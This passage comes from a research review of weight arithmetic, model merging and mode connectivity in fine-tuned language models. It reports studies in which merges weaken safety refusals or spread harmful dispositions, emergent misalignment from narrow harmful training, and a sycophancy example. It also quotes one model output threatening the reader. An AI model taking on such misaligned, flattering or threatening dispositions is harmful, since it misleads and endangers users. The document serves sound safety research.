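2. Subtract one from the other to get a direction, d = θ₊ − θ₋.
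3. Add a multiple of the direction to the base model, θ₀ + αd. A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative α strengthens its opposite.

Subtracting one task vector from the other removes whatever the two fine-tunes have in common. If s is the shared part and h is the contrasting part, then τ₊ = s + h and τ₋ = s − h, so d = τ₊ − τ₋ = 2h. When the task vectors have equal length and a cosine of c, the shared part accounts for (1 + c)/2 of each vector's squared length. At c = 0.3 that is 65 percent, so the weight changes in two fine-tunes with opposite traits can be mostly the same.

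In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on favorable film reviews and another on unfavorable ones. As they moved the weights in a straight line from the negative model to the positive one, the generated text became steadily more positive. Its perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model stayed flat, so by this measure there was no barrier between the two models. Moving somewhat past the positive model made the text more positive still.

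Rofin and colleagues then added the difference between the two fine-tunes' weights to the original model. The resulting text was about as positive as text from a blend of the fine-tunes, with better grammar and lower perplexity. Blends always write in the style of film reviews because both fine-tunes do, but subtracting one fine-tune from the other largely removes that shared style. Rofin and colleagues warn that the lower perplexity is partly an artifact, since they measured it with a GPT-2 model, which assigns lower perplexity to text that resembles GPT-2's own.

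Rofin and colleagues also ran all three models together without changing their weights, adding a multiple of the difference between the two fine-tunes' raw scores to the original model's raw scores. For multiples between 0 and 1, the results were almost identical to those from adding the weight difference. This indirectly supports the assumption that raw scores blend linearly. They also found that blending failed without a shared base, as it did for the separately pretrained models described earlier.

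Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, extended the test to five style traits. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B separately toward each extreme of simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humor. Trained classifiers scored the blends' text. Scores for simplicity, formality and politeness rose almost linearly between the extremes. Scores for sentiment and humor flattened out near one or both ends, as the log-odds formula predicts when the parents are far apart. No blend had a higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than the worse of its parents.

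The traits remained predictable beyond the parents, from about α = −1 to α = 2. Farther out, perplexity rose sharply and the scores became erratic. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also compared the directions of the weight changes. Most were nearly orthogonal, but some pairs trained toward opposite extremes of one trait were more alike than pairs trained on different traits. They suspect this reflects the training texts. The simple and complex models were the least alike of the opposite pairs and the only such pair trained on two different datasets.

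Song and Zheng note that removing a behavior by subtraction is limited in practice because it requires a fine-tune that isolates the behavior. Contrasting pairs of fine-tunes ease this requirement, because each fine-tune can contain other changes as long as its opposite contains them too. The two training sets must then match in everything except the trait.

### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied task arithmetic to the Big Five personality traits. They made ten fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on 10,000 dialogues that displayed a high or low level of one trait, and called the resulting task vectors personality vectors. To measure the traits, they turned a 44-item questionnaire into interview questions and had a GPT model rate the free-form answers from 1 to 5.

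Scaling a single vector gave fine control over its trait, with a correlation above 0.9 between the scaling factor α and the trait's score. Scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 with the agreeableness vectors, but only from 3.0 to 4.2 with a form of activation steering that amplifies or suppresses selected neurons while the model runs. Traits kept getting stronger as α went from 1 to 2. When asked to describe itself, a model with the low-agreeableness vector at α = 2 produced a threat to discard the reader "like the trash you are".

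Subtraction worked less well. In the table below, the columns for adding a vector refer to α = 1, which restores the fine-tune itself.

| Trait | Original model | High vector added | Low vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
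| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the score, but in their own figures it lowered every score relative to the original model. Splitting each vector into a shared part and a contrasting part explains this. All ten vectors had cosines above 0.3 with one another, so a large part of each is common to all, probably including the habit of talking like a person with feelings. Subtracting any of them removes that habit, and the altered models did start to object that an AI has no feelings. The contrasting part explains why subtracting the low-trait vector always left a higher score than subtracting the high-trait one.

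The overlap also made it harder to control several traits at once. When Sun and colleagues added five vectors together, one per trait, the average correlation between intended strength and score fell to 0.58, or 0.65 when DARE randomly thinned the vectors. This was better than activation steering, at 0.43, but worse than describing the desired personality in the prompt, at 0.83. In a separate test of word choice, no method had an average correlation above about 0.3, so traits that the vectors control well in interviews appear much more weakly in the model's ordinary language.

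The vectors also worked on models fine-tuned from the same base for other purposes. A version trained to role-play as Beethoven scored 2.4 on extraversion, and 3.9 after Sun and colleagues merged in the high-extraversion vector. In a Korean version, the same vector raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44, although it came from training on English dialogues. The low-extraversion vector lowered the Korean version's score only slightly, to 3.00.

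### Trading off rewards

The fine-tunes described so far learned opposed behavior by imitation. An earlier paper, *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), uses reinforcement learning instead. People want different things from a model, and training a separate one for every mix of preferences is expensive. *Rewarded soups* therefore trains one fine-tune per reward, all from the same starting weights, and then blends them in whatever proportion a user prefers.

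For this to work, blending must not destroy what each reward encouraged. They state the condition as

R(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢR(θᵢ)

for every one of the rewards R, where the λᵢ are the models' shares and add up to 1. A blend must earn at least the weighted average of what its parents earn. This is linear mode connectivity with rewards in place of a loss.

A model with one weight w shows why a blend can be a good compromise. Let the first reward be −(w − 1)² and the second −(w + 1)², so that the fine-tunes end at w = 1 and w = −1. Each scores 0 on its own reward and −4 on the other, for a mean of −2. Their average, w = 0, scores −1 on both and maximizes the sum of the two rewards. If the second reward is instead −4(w + 1)², the sum is highest at w = −0.6, a blend that is 20% the first fine-tune and 80% the second. In a network with many weights, differences in curvature between the rewards can move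 the best compromise off the line between the two fine-tunes.

The main language experiments used LLaMA-7B with pairs of reward models. For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. The blends satisfied the condition, and they achieved about as good a trade-off between the two rewards as models trained directly on weighted sums of them. On a measure of the area that each set of models failed to reach (lower is better), blending scored 0.367 on news and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while direct training scored 0.340 and 1.186.

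However, these rewards were not really opposed. In several of the other tasks, the reward models all scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in their design and training. *Rewarded soups* provides good evidence that siblings stay connected after reinforcement learning on different rewards, but little evidence about siblings rewarded for contradictory behavior.

A later paper, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), automates the choice of shares by estimating them, with a measure of uncertainty, from one person's choices between pairs of answers. By default it blends LoRA fine-tunes by averaging their two small matrices separately, which isn't the same as averaging the fine-tunes, because each fine-tune's correction is the product of its two matrices. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, 1 and 1 in one model and −1 and −1 in the other, both models make the same correction of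 1. Averaging the matrices separately gives 0 and 0, so the blended model makes no correction.

### Merging an instruct model back toward its base

Developers may also want to undo some of a model's fine-tuning. Instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried to correct this by blending instruct models with the pretrained models they came from. The table covers Gemma-3-12B, and λ is the instruct model's share of the blend. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and the calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. ToxiGen is a test involving toxic statements about social groups, and higher scores are safer.

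| λ | IFEval score (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Calibration error | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 19.4 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 77.1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 86.4 |

Most of these quantities change gradually, and the blends in the middle are more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent. But mixing in only a tenth of the base model lowers the safety score by 28 points, about two thirds of the gap between the parents, while lowering the instruction-following score by less than one point. A developer who checked only the general benchmarks would see almost no decline.

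Qwen2.5-7B showed the same sharp drop. The instruct model scored 82.8, the blend at λ = 0.9 scored 58.1 and the base model scored 60.3. All nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model, although Hu and colleagues write that no merged model is less safe than the base model. Differences of that size may be noise. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat for both models.

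The size of the drop doesn't clearly show how much the model's disposition changed. For Gemma, every blend up to λ = 0.5 scored 43.2 or 43.3, which looks like a floor in the test, such as the score a model would get by answering every item the same way. The drop may therefore mark the point where the model stops handling this kind of question well, and its behavior toward users could change at a different point or more gradually. Counting harmful answers to real requests at λ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 would show whether it does.

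Moving in the other direction, past the instruct model, badly damaged performance. Gemma's IFEval score fell from 75.4 percent at λ = 1.1 to 10.3 percent at λ = 2. Doubling the personality vectors did much less damage, probably because a short fine-tune on dialogues changes the weights far less than a company's full instruction training.

### Whether merges keep refusing

When all the parents refuse harmful requests, their merges seem to refuse them too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair of five task-specific Llama 2 models and gave the ten merges plainly worded harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The requests' average success rate was zero, both for models with 7 billion weights and for those with 13 billion. One would expect this, since averaging preserves what the parents share, but plainly worded requests are also the easiest to refuse.

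In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two full fine-tunes of the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT in equal parts. One had learned to refuse harmful requests disguised by adversarial wording, and the other had learned to label medical prompts with one of four levels of harmfulness.

| Model | Adversarial requests refused (%) | Harm levels labeled correctly (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) |
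|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7 | 0.3 | 92.9 |
| Refusal fine-tune | 88.0 | 0.8 | 73.8 |
| Labeling fine-tune | 0.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Plain average | 81.1 | 12.7 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 0.6 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 85.3 | 0.8 | 72.9 |

The plain average refused 81.1 percent of the adversarial requests. The mean of its parents' rates would predict 44 percent, and the log-odds formula is even further off, at about 20 percent. The averaged model kept its refusal behavior almost intact but nearly lost the ability to label harm.

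Choudhary and colleagues trace this to the lengths of the task vectors. The two vectors are nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.011), so their directions are not opposed. But the refusal vector is four to five times as long in every layer, partly because its training set was about 29 times as large. TIES and similar methods magnify this imbalance because they favor large changes.

When the researchers retrained the refusal model on an equally small dataset, it refused 77.0 percent of adversarial requests, and its plain average with the labeling model refused 58.8 percent. Labeling accuracy did not recover from 10.5 percent. Only the combination of DARE and TIES reversed the outcome, with 29.2 percent refused and 20.0 percent labeled correctly.

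The word "overwrites" in the paper's subtitle may be too strong. Guessing among four levels would be right about 25 percent of the time, so a score of 12.7 percent suggests that most outputs were not valid labels at all. The model might stop answering with labels whenever the labeling task vector is halved, whether or not a refusal vector is added. The labeling fine-tune's refusal rate of 0.8 percent may have a similar explanation, if it answered harmful requests with labels instead of refusing or complying. Refusals could then return once the model stopped producing labels. The experiment lacks a control that adds only half of the labeling vector to the original model, and it covers only one pair of very small models.

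Merging can also spread harmful dispositions. Choudhary and colleagues cite earlier work in which one misaligned model compromised the safety of merges with aligned ones. Such dispositions don't simply add up across the merged models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that became harmful even on unrelated questions after training on narrow bad advice, such as medical advice. Training one model on a fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects made it more broadly harmful than combining separately trained weight changes could explain.

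Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights after training, but none removed the disposition. Blocking a small set of internal directions throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior that the training was meant to teach. These results come from one model, and the edits were not the contrastive subtraction described above. Still, the results are a reason to test a merged or edited model's behavior directly instead of inferring it from the arithmetic on its weights.

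## Whether connected fine-tunes generalize alike

Measuring a loss barrier takes only ordinary held-out data, while testing a model on unfamiliar inputs requires someone to think of those inputs first. Barriers would therefore be very useful to measure if they predicted how two fine-tunes of the same model will differ out of distribution. The best evidence that they do comes from 100 fine-tunes of BERT.

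### One hundred fine-tunes of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's features into a label.

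The 100 models behaved almost the same on ordinary test examples. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples on average. On 72 percent of the examples, either all 100 models were right or all 100 were wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut, the lexical overlap heuristic, is to assume that a second sentence follows from a first whenever all its words appear in the first. By this heuristic, "The lawyer visited the doctor" would wrongly follow from "The doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs where the heuristic fails, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent, and on those that merely swap subject and object it ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so even the best models did poorly. Still, the better models had learned something the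 others had not. They weren't just answering "doesn't follow" more often on all pairs, because all 100 models scored at least 93 percent where the heuristic gives the right answer.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss has many local minima that training is about equally likely to reach, and that small chance differences between runs determine which one each run reaches. They did not examine the loss at points between the models' weights.

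### Groups of connected models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues did so three years later, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They reused the same 100 models and added 100 BERT fine-tunes for QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, and 48 for CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. For each pair of models on a task, they measured the loss on 512 ordinary examples at every tenth of the straight line between the two models.

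They used what they call the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, instead of the plain loss barrier. Suppose the losses along a line are 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0. No blend is worse than the endpoints, so the loss barrier is zero. But the loss rises by 0.3 between the two low points, so the convexity gap is 0.3.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the models on each task into two groups, with smaller gaps within groups than between them. The next table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100: accuracy for MNLI, F1 (which balances missed duplicates against false alarms) for QQP, and the correlation between predicted and true labels for CoLA. The diagnostic tests are the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, question pairs with scrambled word order, and sentences from linguistics papers not used in training.

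| Task | Ordinary test, larger group | Ordinary test, smaller group | Diagnostic test, larger group | Diagnostic test, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | 87.9 | 87.2 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | 60.1 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 57.6 |

Among the MNLI models, the smaller group had twelve members, and none scored above about 16 percent on the misleading pairs. These models tended to do better than the larger group on another HANS test, so they were not simply worse. That test targets the assumption that a sentence implies every clause inside it (for example, that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept"). Juneja and colleagues conclude that the small group treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, while the large group uses sentence structure, including shortcuts based on it.

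The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. On QQP, the groups differ by only 1.2 points on the diagnostic test, and the ordinary test separates them more cleanly, so overall quality could explain the grouping. However, the ordinary scores come from the same data as the convexity gaps, which may exaggerate that separation. On CoLA, the smaller group is a single model, so its better performance than the other 47 on the diagnostic sentences is only suggestive.

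Even on MNLI, a model's group only loosely predicts its behavior. Scores on the misleading pairs have a standard deviation of 11 points in the larger group and 3.3 in the smaller one. With 88 and 12 models in the groups, the variance between groups is 0.88 × 0.12 × 0.205² ≈ 0.0044 and the average variance within them is about 0.0108, so group membership accounts for roughly 29 percent of the variance in scores among the 100 models. If scores in the larger group are normally distributed, two models picked from it at random differ by about 12 points on average.

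*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that splitting the 100 models by their HANS scores is essentially equivalent to splitting them by connectivity. The same bell curve suggests that the two splits differ, since eight or nine models in the larger group would score below the best of the twelve.

A model's exact position predicts how it generalizes better than its group does. Juneja and colleagues replaced group membership with a continuous measure of how close a model lies to each group's center. This measure's correlation with the HANS score had an absolute value of at least 0.65, and models near the boundary behaved a little like the other group. When they used the plain loss barrier instead of the convexity gap, the correlation was 0.49. The sharpness of the loss around each model, which some researchers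 associate with poor generalization, was a much weaker predictor.

The groups stayed separate with longer training. Some QQP models near the boundary drifted toward the larger group, but models near the center of either group became more firmly attached to it. Connections measured early in fine-tuning might therefore predict which shortcuts a model will end up with.

Two further experiments make the link between basins and generalization less clear. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but had longer pretraining with a slightly different objective. Its MNLI fine-tunes did much better on the misleading HANS pairs and formed no clear groups. Yet the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT models, so barriers of that size don't necessarily separate models with distinct strategies. In the other experiment, Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's classifier alone before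 fine-tuning the whole network, so that every run started from nearly the same point. This greatly reduced the convexity gaps and mostly removed the groups, but the distribution of HANS scores shifted only slightly. We would expect a larger shift if separate basins were the main cause of the spread in scores.

### What a barrier implies about mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tried to turn the link into a general principle in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They define a model's mechanisms by its invariances. A model is invariant to a change in one attribute of an image, such as the background, if changing only that attribute does not raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes.

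To create models with different mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs in ten classes, placing it in a position that depended on the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on plain photographs ignored it. The straight line between a network of each kind had a loss barrier, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units, but a curved path of low loss was easy to find.

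They then fine-tuned the networks that relied on the box on photographs without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original on images with boxes, and it still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks and the fine-tuned one lost its reliance on the box. Fine-tuning on clean data can therefore fail to remove this reliance, and in these experiments staying connected to the original network was a sign that the reliance remained.

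This suggested removing the habit by forcing a barrier. While fine-tuning on 2,500 plain photographs, Lubana and colleagues repeatedly picked a point on the line between the current network and the original, and pushed the loss at that point on images with boxes toward 1. A second term made the network's features similar for images with and without boxes. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks whose original training data had boxes in 70 percent of the images. In the last column, the box stays in place but the photograph behind it changes, so a high score means the network relies on the box. Chance is 10 percent.

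| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Box kept, photograph swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| Feature term only | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| Barrier term only | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| Both terms | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |

The barrier term alone ended the reliance on the box here. But a barrier shows only that two models differ, not how. On another of their datasets, where the giveaway was a picture of a fashion item attached to each photograph, the term sometimes made the network treat that picture as evidence against the right class.

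Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two low-loss models cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of hidden units, their mechanisms must differ. Equivalently, low-loss models with the same mechanisms can be linearly connected after allowing for those symmetries. The conjecture does not imply that connected models have the same mechanisms.

Lubana and colleagues do prove a restricted result in the other direction, for a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its units. Each unit replaces negative numbers with zero. As the weights move in a straight line from one model to the other, a unit's output on a given input never rises above the straight line between its two end values, and it falls below that line if the unit is on in one model and off in the other. Every unit has a positive weight in the average, so no other unit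 can make up for the drop. The output therefore stays correct along the whole path only if each unit is on for the same inputs in both models. They argue that this is impossible if the models rely on features of different complexity, such as one that separates the classes at a single threshold and one along which the classes alternate several times.

In that setting, connection rules out one kind of difference. But the argument holds only if all units push the output in the same direction, and in a real network a drop in one unit can offset a drop in another. It also doesn't rule out connected models that rely on different features of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues concede this, noting that any two solutions of a linear system can be blended regardless of which features they use.

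### Two features that agree in training

A model with two weights shows how connected models can disagree. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that in training both features always equal the correct answer y. The output is then (w₁ + w₂)y, so every point with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. Model A, at (1, 0), and model B, at (0, 1), are therefore perfectly connected. But A uses only the first feature and B only the second, so they give opposite answers when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

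For a language model, x₁ might stand for whether a claim is true and x₂ for whether the user believes it. If every user in the training data is right, a fine-tune that tells the truth and one that agrees with the user have the same loss, and so does every blend of the two. We therefore cannot tell from the training data which of them flatters people.

Measuring the barrier on other data can also fail to expose the difference. For example, we can add a term to the model so that its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁w₂x₃, where x₃ is zero throughout training. The table shows the squared error when the correct answer is 1.

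| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Model A | Midpoint | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), as in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, A and B give opposite answers, yet there is no barrier, because the midpoint's loss of 1 is below the endpoints' average loss of 2. In the third row, A and B agree perfectly, but there is a barrier of 1. A barrier measures how the loss of a blend compares with the losses of A and B, so it doesn't show whether A and B agree. To find out whether they differ on some kind of input, one has to run both models on it.

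Whether two models are connected therefore depends on the data used to measure the loss. When Juneja and colleagues built a curved path between one BERT model from each group, the loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed nearly constant, but the loss on the misleading HANS pairs rose to a peak partway along the path. Likewise, the Qwen3 models in the previous section were close to connected on competition mathematics but not on following instructions.

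Within the measured distribution, connection gives some information about behavior. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained copies of a network on separate portions of a dataset and counted how often two models made the same mistake on test images. Models from the same basin did so more often than models from different basins. But even small loss barriers, between 0.1 and 1, could accompany accuracy drops of up to 15 percent.

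How researchers define connection can also determine whether connected fine-tunes count as generalizing alike. In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 with LoRA on English examples and compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned on the same task in another language. They blended the two models and scored the blends in the other language, and they take connection as evidence that the English model generalizes to that language. Nearly all pairs were connected for judging whether one sentence follows from another and for answering questions about a text, but most were not connected for mathematics.

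However, they call a pair connected only if the English fine-tune performs as well as the target-language one, so part of this conclusion is true by definition. Only four of the 27 mathematics pairs qualified for the test, because in the rest the target-language fine-tune was no better than the model it started from. Two of the four had a barrier in the sense used here. In the other two, accuracy only rose from the English model to the target-language one, so there was no such barrier. Those two English models did generalize poorly, but their scores in the target language show that without any blending.

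### Path dependence and the length of pretraining

Training is path-dependent if the result depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the examples. One argument for strong path dependence in large language models starts from the BERT results. BERT's fine-tunes fall into separate basins and use different shortcuts, while fine-tunes of RoBERTa and T5, which had more pretraining, connect and average well. The proposed explanation is that when pretraining has nearly converged, one set of features is clearly the most useful, and every fine-tuning run picks it up. Developers usually pretrain large language models on each text about once and stop long before the loss levels off, so by this argument the models should resemble BERT, and fine-tunes that differ only in random seed should generalize differently.

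The argument depends on inferring similar mechanisms from connection, but neither the conjecture nor most of the experiments support an inference in that direction. RoBERTa is also an awkward example, because its fine-tunes had barriers as large as BERT's. Large models are "not converged" in the sense that more training could still lower their loss, but they have seen far more text than BERT did, and the earlier experiments linked connection to the amount of pretraining, not to how close the loss was to its minimum.

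Yang and Park (2026) test this more directly in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines drawn through four cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two regions.

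The base models' final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Of the 27 base models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 best generalizers, about as many as one would expect by chance.

Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the base models 14 times each, with the examples in different orders, to separate the effects of chance in pretraining from those in fine-tuning. Fine-tunes of strong base models all generalized fairly well, and fine-tunes of weak ones all generalized badly. Scores varied widely only among fine-tunes of base models near the borderline, as 47 of the 278 were. These results suggest that path dependence in fine-tuning depends on the base model, and can differ even between base models with nearly the same loss. All 278 had equally long pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen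 with much more or much less of it.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked the KL divergence between models pretrained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. If the same holds for fine-tuning, chance should matter less in large models, but the paper did not test this.

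Tests of dispositions in larger language models show moderate differences between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested five fine-tunes with different seeds for each combination of base model and dataset, scoring how often they complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning increased harmful compliance in every combination regardless of seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, and part of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers.

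Training method also seems to matter. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how far models agreed with given values after five kinds of training, with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across combinations of model and method. For all three models tested, it was lower after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, than after imitation of example answers.

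These results don't support the prediction that different seeds commonly produce very different models, but experiments of this size could easily miss a minority group like the one among McCoy and colleagues' models. If 12 percent of runs belong to such a group, the chance of seeing none of them is 0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53 with five runs and 0.88³ ≈ 0.68 with three. The harmfulness and value tests also measure average tendencies, whereas HANS uses inputs on which two particular strategies give opposite answers. A fair test of the argument would need dozens of fine-tunes of a large model and diagnostic prompts like those in HANS.

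### Narrow and broad solutions in emergent misalignment

The two-feature problem has practical consequences in emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. A model trained to give reckless financial advice could fit its training data by becoming reckless only about money or by becoming harmful in general. If these two solutions lay in separate basins and chance determined which one a training run reached, some runs should behave much better than others at the same training loss.

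Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with LoRA and varied the learning rate schedule. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, others restarted it from a high value, and others cycled it up and down. A language model judge rated the models' answers to unrelated questions for harmlessness, from 0 to 100.

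They compared pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. A large difference would suggest that another solution fits the data at least as well without the broad harm.

| Question set | Number of questions | Largest difference in harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| General user questions | 24 | 18.8 |
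| General user questions | 50 | 10.2 |
| General user questions | 100 | 8.7 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 24 | 15.7 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 320 | 2.1 |

The difference between runs nearly vanishes when they are tested on hundreds of questions. Most of the difference on 24 questions, which made some runs seem to have escaped the problem, was therefore noise, magnified by picking the largest of many differences. Training loss predicted harmlessness much better than the schedule did. Its correlation with the harmlessness score was 0.75 on the 320 benchmark questions, and the runs that fit the financial data better were more harmful.

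Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that all produce broad misalignment. They did not measure connectivity, so they cannot tell which happened. The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule may be too small a change. They cite earlier evidence that the broad solution is easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one, which would explain why runs that differ only in schedule keep reaching it.

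Small changes to the data make much more difference. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that recasting requests for advice as coding tasks, or coding tasks as requests for advice, sharply reduced broad misalignment even though the content stayed the same. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that answer length matters too. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of that effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Siblings trained on the same harmful content can therefore differ widely in how broadly they misbehave if the data format differs, even where changing only the learning-rate schedule leaves them much alike.

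## Whether distance in weights predicts difference in behavior

The distance between the weights of two sibling fine-tunes is easier to measure than their loss barrier, because computing it doesn't require running either model. If a short distance implied similar dispositions, it would provide a quick way to check whether a new fine-tune still behaves like an old one. A short distance does guarantee some similarity, but the guarantee is very weak, because some changes to a model's weights affect its behavior far more than others of the same length.

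### What continuity guarantees

Let s(θ) be a behavior score, such as the share of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts that flatter the user. If the model samples its answers from its output probabilities, the expected score changes smoothly with the weights. (If it always gives its single most likely answer, the score can jump.) For a smooth score,

|s(θA) − s(θB)| ≤ K‖θA − θB‖,

where K is the steepest slope of s, in any direction, at any point on the line between the two models. The most sensitive direction therefore sets K, even if the two models differ in a quite different direction.

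A short step of length r changes the score s by about r‖g‖c, where g is the gradient of s and c is the cosine of the angle between the step and g. A step along the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, has c = 1. In n dimensions, the squared cosines between a direction and n perpendicular axes add up to 1. For a random direction each averages 1/n, so c is typically about 1/√n in size. With ten billion weights, √n is 100,000, so a random step typically changes the score about 100,000 times less than an equally long step along the gradient.

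Suppose a step of 0.01 along the gradient raises the flattery rate by 10 percentage points. With the same slope, a random step of length 1 would typically change the rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Two models one unit apart could therefore flatter at almost the same rate or at completely different rates, and we couldn't tell which from the distance alone. Curvature matters more over longer steps, but a random step is affected only by the average curvature over all directions, which can be far below the largest.

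Fine-tuning moves the weights along the gradient of a training loss rather than at random, so if the training examples reward flattery even slightly, the update will lean toward g. A cosine of 0.01 between the update and g is nearly a right angle, but in a model with ten billion weights it gives 1,000 times the effect of a typical random step of the same size.

### Safety basins

Experiments have found the insensitivity to random changes that this argument predicts. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, altered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna). They drew a random direction, scaled it so that a full step in each layer was as long as that layer's weights, and tested the model at points along the step. At each point they gave it 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

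Refusal rates did not change near the original weights, then dropped almost all at once farther away. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. Scores on mathematics, history and policy questions instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. The models broke down completely once the change exceeded half the length of the weight vector. The fine-tunes that Khan and colleagues measured had moved by only 0.44 percent of the length of their weight vectors.

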